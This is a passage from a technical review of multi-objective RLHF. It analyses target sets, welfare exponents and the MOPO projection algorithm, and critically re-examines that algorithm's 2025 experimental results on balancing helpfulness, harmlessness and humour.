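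Since $c^*$ is unknown, the developer can also look for it by binary search, which Miryoosefi and colleagues suggested for ApproPO. If $c^*$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, four trials narrow it to a range of width 0.05, and each trial takes a full run of the method.

If a product needs at least 0.85 on both objectives, $c = 0.85$ is the right level, and the developer has no reason to tune it toward $c^*$.

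With $p = 1$, the target level matters little, because the direction is always α and an unreachable level gives the policy that maximises the α-weighted sum.

### Averages and single responses

The combined score applies to a policy's average scores. Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and safety, and a policy gives a response scored (2, 0) half the time and one scored (0, 2) the other half. Its reward vector is (1, 1), which meets the target for $p = -\infty$ and $c = 1$. But every individual response fails the same requirement because it scores zero on either helpfulness or safety.

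The alternative is to combine the scores of each response first and average afterwards. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this for several parties with different preferences. One of its objectives multiplies the parties' rewards, as in the Nash welfare function from economics. The paper applies this objective to each prompt separately, with a policy that gives a single fixed response to each prompt, so the rewards are multiplied before the average is taken.

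Jensen's inequality relates the two orders. Write $F$ for the combined score. For $p \le 1$ it is a concave function, so for random response scores $r$ with no negative entries,

$$F\big(\mathbb{E}[r]\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(r)\big]$$

A policy whose responses have an average combined score of at least $c$ therefore has a reward vector in the target set. The reverse is false, because for the alternating policy and $p = -\infty$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The only value for which the two sides are always equal is $p = 1$, because the order of averaging and combining then makes no difference.

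Scoring a policy by its averages instead of response by response can change which policy is better. Suppose a steady policy always gives a third response, which scores (0.9, 0.9). The alternating policy is better by its averages, because its lowest average is 1 and the steady policy's is 0.9. The steady policy is better when each response is scored separately, because its lowest score is 0.9 and the alternating policy's is 0. Most people would probably choose the steady policy for a given prompt.

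Averages are easier to defend when they are taken across different prompts. A good assistant answers a cooking question in full and refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal is the right response, but it may score 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Multiplying the two scores gives it 0, the same as a response that is useless and harmful. Averaging each score over all prompts lets the helpful cooking answer offset the refusal's low helpfulness score.

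Combining each response's scores before averaging doesn't protect every response either. A policy that scores (2, 2) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise has an average lowest score of 1. To keep responses from falling below some level, the developer has to limit how often that happens, for instance by making the share of responses above the level an objective.

### Several groups of users

Groups of users may want different target sets as well as different rewards. One group may care mostly about helpfulness and tolerate imbalance, while another wants a minimum on every objective. In Xiong and Singh's framework, each group has its own target set, and the developer can either look for consensus or combine the groups' distances to their target sets.

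Consensus means reaching the intersection of the groups' target sets, which is convex because each set is convex. The intersection of these particular sets is never empty, since high enough scores on every objective satisfy all of them, but the model may be unable to reach it.

In the ellipse example, suppose group A wants at least 0.8 on both objectives. Group B uses $p = 1$ with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and wants a combined score of at least 1.1. The equal-weights policy at (1.79, 0.45) satisfies only B, and the balanced policy at (0.894, 0.894) satisfies only A. The vector (1.2, 0.8) satisfies both, since both scores are at least 0.8 and 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12.

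If group B raises its level to 1.4, no policy satisfies both groups. The reachable vector nearest to the intersection is about (1.48, 0.67), which gives B a combined score of 1.32 and leaves A's lower entry at 0.67. Both groups miss their targets, although the developer could have fully satisfied either one. If B needed only 1.1 all along, overstating its level moved the policy in its favour at A's expense. A developer who collects target levels from competing groups should therefore expect some exaggeration.

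The second option adds up the policy's distances from each group's target set. Xiong and Singh call this penalty malfare, a term from *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021), where it means the overall harm to a population, in contrast to its overall welfare. How the distances are combined determines how the groups share the shortfall. Suppose one policy is at distance 0 from group A's set and 0.5 from group B's, and another is at distance 0.3 from both. The first policy has the lower average distance (0.25 against 0.3), but the second has the lower average squared distance (0.09 against 0.125). Raising the distances to a higher power brings the penalty closer to counting only the worst-served group.

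A combined penalty can also weight groups by size. Cousins points out that with population weights, splitting a group into equally badly off subgroups doesn't change the total. Without these weights, a group could double its influence by splitting into two such subgroups.

### Learning the importance weights from people

Few users could say what $\alpha$ they want. Xiong and Singh therefore consider learning it by asking people to name an objective, which is easier than giving numbers. If people name each objective with a probability equal to its importance, the share of answers naming objective $i$ estimates $\alpha_i$. For example, if 620 of 1,000 people name harmlessness, the estimate is 0.62, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

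The effect of such an error depends on $p$. In the ellipse example, changing the importance of harmlessness from 0.62 to 0.65 moves the best reward vector from (1.55, 0.63) to (1.47, 0.68) with $p = 1$, but only from (1.23, 0.79) to (1.18, 0.81) with $p = 0$. With $p = -\infty$, the change has no effect.

The assumption about how people answer is a bigger worry than sampling error. If everyone thinks harmlessness is slightly more important than helpfulness and answers accurately, everyone names harmlessness and its estimated importance is 1. The shares are good estimates only if answers vary between people or prompts in about the right proportions. Naming an objective also gives no information about $p$ or $c$, so the developer still has to choose how much imbalance to tolerate and what target level to require.

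### What the zero point and the scale do to c

A level of 1.2 has meaning only relative to the reward models that produce the scores. Economics had this problem before language models existed. Cousins notes that nearly all welfare functions that satisfy the standard axioms need non-negative inputs, and that there is no clearly neutral way to turn a machine learning loss into a non-negative benefit. The exceptions are the plain sum and the minimum, for which minimising harm and maximising benefit are equivalent. For welfare functions with exponents between those two cases, the choice of zero point can change the result.

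With $p = 0$ and equal importance, the best reward vector on the ellipse is (1.41, 0.71). Adding 10 to both scores moves the zero point and cancels much of the effect of choosing $p = 0$. The best policy is then the one that originally scored (1.75, 0.49), close to the result for an ordinary average. Its shifted scores, 11.75 and 10.49, are proportionally much closer together, so the product hardly penalises the imbalance.

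Zhong and colleagues have to fix a zero for the same reason, and they consider two options. The first sets zero at the worst available response, which makes every score non-negative. But a language model can produce extremely bad text, so this zero may be very low, and the product would then behave much like a sum. The second sets zero at the reference policy, so that the product multiplies the parties' gains from training.

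Adding the same constant to both objectives' scores doesn't affect the max-min policy, but adding it to only one does. Adding 0.5 to every harmlessness score, which comparisons can't reveal, changes the max-min policy from one with original scores of (0.894, 0.894) to a less harmless one with original scores of (1.27, 0.77).

Xiong and Singh assume a baseline policy with known average scores, which settles the constants. If the baseline scores 0 on every objective, the target set contains only policies that do at least as well as the baseline on each one after the KL penalty, even with $p = 1$. The level then has a rough interpretation, since a response half a point better than another should win 62% of comparisons. But setting the same level for every objective now means requiring the same improvement over the baseline on each. If the baseline is already very cautious and not very helpful,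 $c = 0.5$ with $p = -\infty$ requires the new policy to be even more cautious.

The scale of the scores also matters. In a Bradley-Terry model, scores are more widely spread on objectives where annotators agree more readily, whether or not the differences have serious consequences. If the harmlessness scores on the ellipse were twice as large, the max-min policy would be the one that originally scored (1.41, 0.71). With β = 0.1 and a divergence of 2, the KL penalty subtracts 0.2 from every objective, so a policy needs an average reward of at least 1.1 on each to reach a level of 0.9.

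Errors in the scores are less of a problem for a distance than for a combined score. Cousins warns that some welfare functions, including the geometric mean, are statistically unstable. With $p = 0$ and equal importance, raising the second entry of (1, 0.0001) to 0.01 raises the combined score tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. The distance to a target set cannot change by more than the reward vector does, which here is less than 0.01.

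Since comparisons can't determine $c$, in practice the developer sets it, along with the zero and the scale that give it meaning. A user group, a customer or a regulator could set it instead, but only if the requirement uses a measure that outsiders can check, such as the share of replies that reviewers mark as unsafe. If the requirement is stated in reward points, the developer can meet a higher level by refitting the reward model with a different constant.

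## The 2025 algorithm that turns projections into training weights

Xiong and Singh named their algorithm Multi-Objective Projection Optimization (MOPO). Like ApproPO, it has no opponent and alternates between choosing weights and finding a policy for them. The developer supplies comparisons for each objective and a target set, and picks starting weights $w_1$, for example equal ones. Each round $t$ then has five steps:

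1. Find the policy $\pi_t$ that maximises the weighted sum of the rewards, with weights $w_t$, minus the KL penalty.
2. Estimate its reward vector $v_t$, subtracting the KL penalty from every entry.
3. Average the reward vectors so far to get $\bar v_t = \frac{1}{t}(v_1 + \dots + v_t)$.
4. Find the projection $z_t$ of this average onto the target set.
5. Compute the projection direction $u_t$ and divide it by the sum of its entries. The result is $w_{t+1}$.

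After $T$ rounds, MOPO returns a mixture that gives each of the $T$ policies equal probability. For step 3, implementers should follow the paper's text, because the pseudocode omits the division of the newest vector by $t$.

The exponent $p$ and the target level $c$ affect the algorithm only through the projection. Step 1 is a weighted-sum problem whatever the target, so the developer can solve it with any method for weighted sums, including PPO and MOD. MOD's product formula fails for non-linear combined scores, and MOPO avoids this problem by never maximising the combined score directly.

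Step 5 turns a unit vector such as (0.6, 0.8) into the weights (0.43, 0.57). This doesn't change which policy is best, because every entry of the reward vector contains the same KL penalty, so multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the whole weighted sum by that constant. Making the weights add up to 1 sets the total penalty to exactly β times the divergence, as in ordinary RLHF.

### Why no weight is negative

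A negative weight on helpfulness would train the model to be less helpful. MOPO never produces negative weights, because if a vector is in one of its target sets, so is every vector with higher entries. If the average were more harmless than its projection, raising the projection's harmlessness to match would give a vector in the target set that is closer to the average. But the projection is by definition the closest one. The same argument applies to every objective, so the direction from the average to its projection has no negative entries.

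The same holds for the intersection of several groups' target sets, but not for a target with an upper limit. If a developer included response length as an objective and capped it, the weight on length would be negative whenever the average response exceeded the cap.

With $p = 1$, the direction is always α, so MOPO solves the same problem in every round, which is ordinary weighted-sum training.

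Xiong and Singh add the condition that $c$ must be large. When $c$ is small, the direction can differ from α if a penalised score is negative. With equal importance and $c = 1$, moving an average of (1.8, −0.5) along α would give (2.15, −0.15), but the target set excludes negative entries. The projection is therefore (2, 0), and the weights become (0.29, 0.71).

### Pessimistic and optimistic reward estimates

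The developer doesn't know the true rewards in step 1, and several reward functions may explain the comparisons about equally well. The offline version of MOPO, which works from a fixed set of $M$ comparisons per objective, chooses among them by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi} J_w(r^{\theta},\pi) \;+\; \eta\sum_{i} L_i(\theta_i)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ contains the reward models' parameters, $J_w$ is the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and $L_i$ is the Bradley-Terry fitting loss for objective $i$. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, this method picks one under which even the best policy scores low. For example, if the data contain few very long answers, two reward functions might fit almost equally well even though one scores such answers 3 and the other 1. The pessimistic choice is the one that scores them 1, so the policy gets less reward for producing answers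 of a kind that annotators have rarely judged.

The known baseline policy matters because, without its fixed average reward, the minimisation could lower every score by a constant and the fit would be no worse.

Xiong and Singh set η to $1/\sqrt M$. The loss is a sum over $M$ comparisons, so the second term grows like $\sqrt M$, and the data outweigh the pessimism as $M$ grows.

The online version collects new comparisons in every round and is optimistic. It maximises $\max_\pi J_w - \eta\sum_i L_i$, which favours the reward function that scores long answers 3. The policy then writes some long answers and people compare them, so the new data correct the score if it was too high. Both ideas come from Cen and colleagues' 2024 work on training with a single reward.

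The online version also learns the importance weights α. In each round the model writes two responses to a prompt. Each group of users names the objective on which the responses differ most and picks the better response on that objective. Xiong and Singh assume that a group names objective $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha_i\,|r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)|\big)$$

A group that gives helpfulness an importance of 0.3 and harmlessness 0.7 names harmlessness 60% of the time when the gap is 1 on both, but only 45% of the time when the helpfulness gap is 3. The share of answers naming an objective therefore depends on the gaps as well as the objective's importance, so the algorithm has to correct for the gaps using its current reward estimates. The target set changes as the estimate of α changes.

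### A version without reward models

Both versions can do without separate reward models by using the identity behind DPO. The developer trains one policy $\pi_i$ per objective directly on the comparisons, and MOD's product formula gives the policy for any weights. The reward vector also follows from the policies. If $C$ is the baseline policy's known average reward, Xiong and Singh's formula for its entries can be written as

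$$v_{t,i} \;=\; \Big(C - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]\Big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

The bracket is the best penalised score that any policy can get on objective $i$. A policy's penalised score is lower than this by β times its divergence from the specialist for that objective. In the three-response example with β = 3, the best penalised helpfulness is 6.93. The equal-weights MOD policy has a divergence of 0.37 from the helpfulness specialist, so its penalised helpfulness is 6.93 − 3 × 0.37 = 5.82.

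This version takes a lot of compute. The optimistic or pessimistic term depends on the combined policy, so the developer has to train all the specialists together and retrain them whenever the weights change. Each gradient step also needs responses from both the baseline policy and the combined policy.

### Directions for several groups

If the developer wants consensus, step 4 projects onto the intersection of the groups' target sets and nothing else changes. If the developer instead minimises the combined penalty, step 4 projects the average onto each group's set separately. Let $\delta_n$ be the distance to group $n$'s set, $u_n$ the projection direction and $\zeta_n$ the group's share of the total weight. The next weights are proportional to

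$$\sum_{n} \zeta_n\,\delta_n^{\,2q-1}\,u_n$$

where the exponent $q \ge 1$ sets how strongly the penalty concentrates on the worst-served group. A group whose target the average already meets has $\delta_n = 0$ and drops out.

Suppose two groups count equally. The average is 0.1 short of group A's target, entirely on helpfulness, and 0.3 short of group B's, entirely on harmlessness. With $q = 1$, the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.25, 0.75). With $q = 2$, the distances are cubed, and the weights are about (0.04, 0.96). A high $q$ therefore directs almost all the training at group B until the two groups are about equally far from their targets.

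### How close the mixture gets

Let $D(\pi)$ be the distance from a policy's reward vector to the target set, $\pi^*$ the policy for which it is smallest and $\tilde\pi_T$ the mixture policy. For the offline version with one target set, or with several groups seeking consensus, Xiong and Singh prove that with high probability

$$D(\tilde\pi_T) - D(\pi^*) \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\sqrt m}{\sqrt T}\right) + \frac{m^{3/2}\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt M}\;\tilde O\!\left(\mathrm{poly}\Big(e^{B'},\; \frac{1}{\lambda + 1/M}\Big)\right)$$

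Each of the $m$ objectives has a true reward between 0 and $B$. The theorem assumes that each reward is a linear function of $k$ known features of the prompt and response, with a parameter vector of length at most $B'$. This assumption lets the guarantee apply to text because the bound depends on $k$, whereas Yu and colleagues' bound depends on the number of states.

The first term falls at Blackwell's rate, with a constant of 2 in the proof. With two objectives and rewards between 0 and 1, the term is therefore 1.07 after seven rounds and 0.1 after 800.

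The second term depends on λ, which measures how well the comparisons cover the features. λ is the average squared difference between the two responses in a comparison, measured along the combination of features that varies least, for the objective with the poorest data. If length is a feature and annotators only compare responses of equal length, then λ = 0. The fraction $1/(\lambda+1/M)$ then equals $M$, and the bound grows as the developer adds data of the same kind.

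The factor $e^{B'}$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the score gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell such gaps apart. With two objectives, 4,096 features and 44,000 comparisons per objective (about the size of Bai and colleagues' first helpfulness batch), the fraction in front is 0.86, but $e^{B'}$ is about 150 when $B' = 5$. The theorem establishes how the error falls with more data, but it isn't useful for deciding how much to collect.

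The online guarantee also falls like $1/\sqrt T$, but with worse constants. One factor in the proof is $\exp(4/\beta)$, which is about $2\times10^{17}$ for β = 0.1. The bound also requires the best policy's responses to differ from the reference policy's by some minimum amount on every objective, since otherwise too little can be learned about α from people's answers. Because the bound divides by the size of $p$, it doesn't cover the geometric mean, where $p = 0$.

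The error bound for the combined group penalty shrinks only as $T^{-1/(2q)}$, because the proof bounds the $2q$-th power of the penalty with an error of order $1/T$ and then takes the root. Halving the error bound takes 4 times as many rounds with $q = 1$, 16 times with $q = 2$ and 64 times with $q = 3$. A developer who raises $q$ to protect the worst-served group therefore gets a much weaker guarantee.

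### Why the proof works for unreachable targets

The proof starts from the same expansion as Blackwell's. Write $d_t$ for the distance from $\bar v_t$ to the target set and $A$ for the largest distance between a reward vector and a projection. Then

$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 d_t^2 \;+\; 2t\,d_t\,\big(u_t\cdot z_t - u_t\cdot v_{t+1}\big) \;+\; A^2$$

The bracket is the amount by which the new policy misses the weighted sum that Blackwell's rule requires. It is never positive if the target is reachable and the rewards are known. It may be positive if the target is out of reach, so the proof has to bound it.

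Let $s^*$ be the reward vector of the nearest policy $\pi^*$, and let $D^*$ be its distance to the target set. Some vector in the set lies within $D^*$ of $s^*$. Because $u_t$ has unit length, the weighted sums of these two vectors differ by at most $D^*$. The lowest weighted sum in the target set, $u_t\cdot z_t$, is therefore at most $u_t\cdot s^* + D^*$. The new policy maximises the weighted sum, so $u_t\cdot v_{t+1}$ is at least $u_t\cdot s^*$. Together, these bounds show that the miss is at most $D^*$.

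The bound for approximate play in Blackwell's game then limits the final distance to at most $D^* + A/\sqrt T$. On the ellipse with a level of 1.2 on both objectives, $D^*$ is 0.38, so the average's distance from the target set converges to 0.38, the smallest any policy can achieve.

Two gaps remain between this argument and the theorem. The first is that the average reward vector can differ slightly from the mixture policy's reward vector, because the KL penalty isn't linear. But the penalty is convex, so the mixture scores at least as high as the average on every objective, and raising a vector's scores never moves it further from one of these target sets.

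The other gap is that the algorithm uses fitted rewards. Good coverage limits their error for every policy at once, and the remaining error adds the $1/\sqrt M$ term. Pessimistic methods are usually attractive because the data need to cover only the policy the developer hopes to find. MOPO's theorem requires coverage of every feature, so it lacks that advantage.

### The practical version

Most developers cannot run hundreds of training jobs on a language model, so Xiong and Singh also give a practical version. The developer trains one policy per objective at the start, and MOD combines them for whatever weights a round requires, without further training. In each round, the developer generates responses, scores them and computes a projection. Xiong and Singh used seven rounds and estimated each reward vector from 100 samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, each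 estimate has a standard error of 0.1.

Xiong and Singh describe this version as "nearly training-free". Changing $p$, $c$ or α only requires repeating the rounds, whereas a method that trains on a combined reward has to start training again. The practical version needs reward models to score the responses, so no version of MOPO avoids both reward models and repeated training.

It also changes the projection rule. Instead of averaging the reward vectors and projecting the average, it projects the latest policy's reward vector, divides the direction by its sum, and averages these directions over all rounds so far. The average direction supplies the next weights. On the ellipse with $p = -\infty$ and $c = 0.894$, and with exact scores, it does the following:

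| Round | Weights | Reward vector | Distance to target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.79, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.79, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| 4 | (1/3, 2/3) | (1.41, 0.71) | 0.19 |
| 5 | (1/4, 3/4) | (1.11, 0.83) | 0.06 |
| 6 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.894, 0.894) | 0 |

The first policy falls short only on harmlessness, so the first direction is (0, 1). The starting weights don't count toward the average, so all the weight moves to harmlessness. The second policy has no helpfulness, so the second direction is (1, 0) and the average returns to equal weights. The next three policies fall short on harmlessness, so the weight on helpfulness drops to a fifth.

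The exact hit depends on the numbers chosen for this example. Every direction is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so after five directions the weight on helpfulness must be a multiple of one fifth, and this ellipse requires exactly one fifth. If the highest reachable helpfulness were 1.5 instead of 2, the best balanced level would be 0.832 and the required weight about 0.308. Over seven rounds, the weights on helpfulness would be 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.33. The last policy would score (0.90, 0.80), about 0.03 short on harmlessness.

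The theoretical version behaves quite differently on the original ellipse, again starting from equal weights and using exact scores:

| Round | Weights | Policy's reward vector | Average so far | Distance of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.79, 0.45) | (1.79, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.89, 0.72) | 0.17 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.82) | 0.31 |
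| 4 | (0.79, 0.21) | (1.98, 0.13) | (0.94, 0.64) | 0.25 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.72) | 0.23 |
| 6 | (0.44, 0.56) | (1.69, 0.54) | (0.91, 0.69) | 0.21 |

The policies swing between extremes, and their average approaches the target slowly because the average of two extreme policies lies well inside the ellipse. Three of the six policies have a helpfulness of 0, so the mixture policy would answer half of all prompts with one of these three.

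If MOD supplies the policies, the mixture is easy to deploy, since the developer only has to store six sets of weights and draw one for each prompt. But a user could ask the same question twice and get a full answer the first time and a refusal the second. Few developers would want that, and Xiong and Singh's practical version doesn't build a mixture.

### When averaged directions work and when they don't

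Xiong and Singh average the directions because this "can lead to a more stable result". That is plausible, since each new direction changes the average less than the one before. But their theorems cover only the theoretical versions, and they don't prove convergence for averaged directions.

A partial argument for the method shows that if the practical version settles, it settles on the policy nearest the target set. Suppose the weights settle at $w$ and the reward vector at $v$, with $v$ outside the set. The average direction can settle at $w$ only if $w$ is the normalised projection direction from $v$. Since $v$ maximises the weighted sum for $w$, every other reachable vector has at least as large a shortfall under these weights. The distance to a convex set is never less than the shortfall under unit weights, and for $v$ the two are equal, so no reachable vector is closer to the set than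 $v$.

The practical version may not settle. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, no weighted sum reliably reaches the target of helpfulness at least 7 and harmlessness at least 5, so the practical version would keep switching between full and careful answers as the weight on helpfulness approached 0.625. The theoretical version avoids this problem because its mixture gets as close to the target as the developer likes.

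A KL penalty smooths out the switching, but with β = 0.1 only a narrow range of weights meets the target. I start the practical version from equal weights and leave the penalty out of the scores, as before. In round 7 its policy gives the full answer 97% of the time and has a harmlessness of about 2.2, and it first reaches the target in round 22. This is a harsh test because real models respond more gradually to the weights, but it shows that a developer should keep the best policy found so far instead of automatically taking the last one.

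### An objection about neural networks

In the April 2026 review *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, Paxton concludes that Blackwell's convergence guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models. The guarantee requires a convex target set and exact best responses, but training uses an approximate, learned value function and adjusts a neural network whose reward is not a concave function of its parameters. Paxton adds that widely used RLHF pipelines aren't approachability algorithms.

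MOPO's proof assumes that step 1 finds the exact best policy for the fitted rewards. Unlike ApproPO's bound, MOPO's has no term for training error. The practical version has further errors of this kind, because PPO only approximately optimises each specialist and MOD works one token at a time.

Non-convexity on its own weakens the guarantee less than the objection suggests. The proof doesn't use the shape of the reward as a function of the network's parameters, and only requires each round's policy to do about as well on the weighted sum as the nearest policy would. If every policy falls short of that by up to ε, the bound on the final distance grows by ε. But nobody can measure ε for a language model, because that would require knowing how well the best possible policy scores.

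The assumption of linear rewards is harder to defend. It is reasonable for a reward model that fits only a final layer on a frozen network, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features during fitting. Xiong and Singh call the assumption purely theoretical and don't use it in the practical version, so that version also lacks the $1/\sqrt M$ guarantee.

Paxton also mistakenly describes the target set as the Pareto frontier of human preferences, and later lists non-convex targets of this kind as an open problem. MOPO's target set is the set of acceptable reward vectors, which is convex for every $p \le 1$. The Pareto frontier is part of the reachable set and depends on what the model can do. On the ellipse, it is the curve from (2, 0) to (0, 1), which isn't convex because the midpoint of its endpoints, (1, 0.5), lies below it. If that curve were the target, the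 equal-weights policy would already have reached it in round 1, and so would a policy with no helpfulness.

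## What the 2025 experiments measured

Xiong and Singh tested the practical version of MOPO, in which MOD combines one specialist model per objective and the projection rule chooses the weights. They started from LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in July 2023, so the model was already old when their preprint appeared in February 2025. (The figures below come from that preprint, which they last revised five months before the conference.)

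The reference policy in the 2025 experiments was the model after fine-tuning on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The experiments then used PPO to train three specialists, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, each with its own public reward model. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models are versions of GPT-2 large, a much smaller network from 2019.

Each experiment used only two objectives, harmlessness and either helpfulness or humour. The main measure was the Euclidean distance from a policy's reward vector to the target set, so a smaller distance is better.

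### Distances to the target with p = 0.5

The first experiments used $p = 0.5$, with a target level of 0.5 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.3 for harmlessness and humour. These are the distances for MOPO and for MOD with fixed weights:

| Importance of harmlessness | Helpfulness: MOPO | Helpfulness: MOD | Humour: MOPO | Humour: MOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
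| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

MOPO is closer to the target than MOD in nine of the ten settings. Some of its leads are large when helpfulness is the second objective. With humour, the two methods are within 0.006 of each other in three of the five settings, and MOD is slightly ahead in one of those three. Rewarded soups never beat MOPO, but when harmlessness and helpfulness are equally important, the soup's distance is 0.078, which is smaller than MOD's.

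The fourth method computes the combined score of each response and trains a policy on it directly. Its distance from the target is 1.314 in the same equal-importance setting, and it loses to MOPO in all ten settings. It is the only competitor here that optimises a non-linear score. The combined score needs non-negative inputs, so Xiong and Singh replaced every negative reward with zero. Raising a response's harmlessness from −3 to −1 then earns no extra reward, and they suspect that this left PPO with too little to learn from. The trained policy must have a negative average on at least one objective, because any policy without one would be within 0.71 of this target.

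Negative averages also explain MOD's worst result. When harmlessness has an importance of 0.9, every reward vector without a negative entry is within 0.62 of the target, but MOD is 1.137 away. At least one of its average rewards must therefore be negative, probably helpfulness, since it has little weight in this setting. The target set excludes negative averages, and MOPO's projection takes this into account, whereas fixed weights cannot. MOPO's lead here thus depends on where zero falls on the public reward models' scales.

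### Two ways of choosing weights for the same decoder

With the right weights, MOD could produce any policy that practical MOPO can return. The comparison with MOD is therefore between two ways of choosing weights. MOPO had seven attempts at each target, one per round, while MOD had only one.

MOD's single attempt used the importance values α as its weights, but the weights that reach a target with $p = 0.5$ usually differ from α. On the ellipse from the earlier sections, suppose the objectives are equally important, $p = 0.5$ and the target level is 1.04. A weighted sum with equal weights gives (1.79, 0.45), which is 0.04 from the target. The same method reaches the target with weights of about (0.39, 0.61).

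*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on choosing weights while the model answers, describes MOD's weights as hyperparameters, settings that a developer tunes. A fairer test would let MOD and rewarded soups try seven sets of weights with 100 samples each, the same budget as MOPO, and keep the policy nearest the target.

On the ellipse, seven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 reduce the distance from 0.04 to 0.013. Practical MOPO with exact scores reaches the target in its third round, so it still does better, but by much less. Two objectives are the easiest case for a simple search because there is only one weight to vary. The projection rule should have a bigger advantage with four or five objectives, because the number of possible weightings grows quickly, but Xiong and Singh didn't test that.

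A stronger baseline would also adjust its own weights, as *MPO* (2025) does. MPO, a separate method from MOPO, combines existing policies by the same kind of product as MOD and computes the weights with stochastic mirror descent, which updates them a little after each batch of data. According to its abstract, it achieves balanced performance that matches or beats existing models with much less computation. MPO appeared in the same month as MOPO, so its absence from the experiments is understandable, but a comparison would show how much of MOPO's benefit comes from projections and how much from adjusting the weights at all.

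### Max-min RLHF on the worst objective

For $p = -\infty$, Xiong and Singh compared MOPO with the max-min RLHF of Chakraborty and colleagues, and gave the reward vectors themselves. The distances in this table follow from those vectors and the stated target levels:

| Objectives | Target level | MOPO | Distance | Max-min RLHF | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness, humour | 1.5 | (1.097, 1.297) | 0.45 | (1.530, 1.146) | 0.35 |
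| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.5 | (0.034, 0.497) | 0.47 | (−0.135, 0.393) | 0.64 |

Xiong and Singh write that MOPO achieves "stable and better performance", and that the better pair of scores is the one with the larger minimum. By that standard, MOPO is better only in the second comparison. In the first, its lower score is 1.097, below max-min RLHF's 1.146.

A target level that is too high can lower the worst objective, as in the ellipse example, and 1.5 may be more than any policy could reach on both objectives. But that can't fully explain why MOPO loses to max-min RLHF, which is also nearer to the target in Euclidean distance, the quantity MOPO minimises. MOPO wins more clearly on harmlessness and helpfulness, scoring higher on both, but its average harmlessness is barely above zero, and the required level is 0.5.

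### Two groups with different targets

The last experiments gave two groups different target sets and measured the distance to the intersection of those sets. They compared MOPO with a variant of max-min RLHF that gives each response the lowest of three numbers: its two scores and a combined score based on their square roots. MOPO was closer to the intersection in seven of the ten settings.

Only five of those settings effectively involve two groups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the second group has $p = -\infty$ and a target level of 0, so its target set contains every reward vector without a negative entry. The first group's target set already excludes negative entries, so the intersection is the first group's target set. As expected, MOPO's distances match those from the single-group experiment to within 0.001.

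For harmlessness and humour, the second group requires at least 1 on both objectives, which is a real additional requirement. MOPO wins three of these five comparisons and loses two:

| Importance of harmlessness | MOPO | Max-min variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.408 | 0.992 |
| 0.3 | 0.577 | 1.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.429 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.406 | 0.208 |

The variant wins twice even though its reward contains neither group's target level. Xiong and Singh point out that its results are erratic. The importance values α probably explain little of this, because they affect the reward only when both of a response's scores are above 1. If either score is below 1, the lower score is always the smallest of the three numbers. Much of the scatter may come from PPO itself, and several runs per setting would show how much.

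A policy can't be further from one group's target than from the intersection of the groups' targets, since the intersection lies inside each target. At equal importance, the max-min variant's policy is therefore at most 0.429 from the first group's target. In the single-group experiment, MOPO missed that same target by 0.720, even though it had no second group to satisfy. If both experiments scored policies in the same way, MOPO ended at least 0.29 further away than necessary.

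More rounds might not have helped much. MOD with equal weights was already at 0.723, so seven rounds of changing the weights gained only 0.003. The specialists, or the method of combining them one token at a time, more likely limited the result. PPO can train a policy that no combination of the existing specialists reproduces, but this requires a new training run.

### A mismatch in the target level

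The distances for harmlessness and humour don't fit the definition of the target set. With $p = 0.5$ and equal importance, max-min RLHF's vector (1.530, 1.146) has a combined score of 1.33, which is above the target level of 1.3, so its distance should be zero. MOPO's vector from the max-min comparison, (1.097, 1.297), should be 0.15 from the target set. Yet the smallest distance in the single-group experiment is 0.720.

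One possible explanation is that the experiments left out the outer power $1/p$ in the combined score, as Xiong and Singh do when they write the reward for the two-group baseline. A stated level of 1.3 would then mean a true level of $1.3^2 = 1.69$, and MOPO's vector would be 0.70 from the target, close to the distances of 0.720 and 0.708 in the two experiments. Alternatively, the experiments may have scored the policies differently.

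If the missing power is the cause, the stated level of 0.5 for harmlessness and helpfulness corresponds to 0.25, so MOPO's best result, the distance of 0.015, was for an easier target than the paper describes. The ranking of the methods would still hold, because all were tested against the same target, but a developer couldn't use the numbers to judge how high a level MOPO can reach.

### Noise, judges and individual responses

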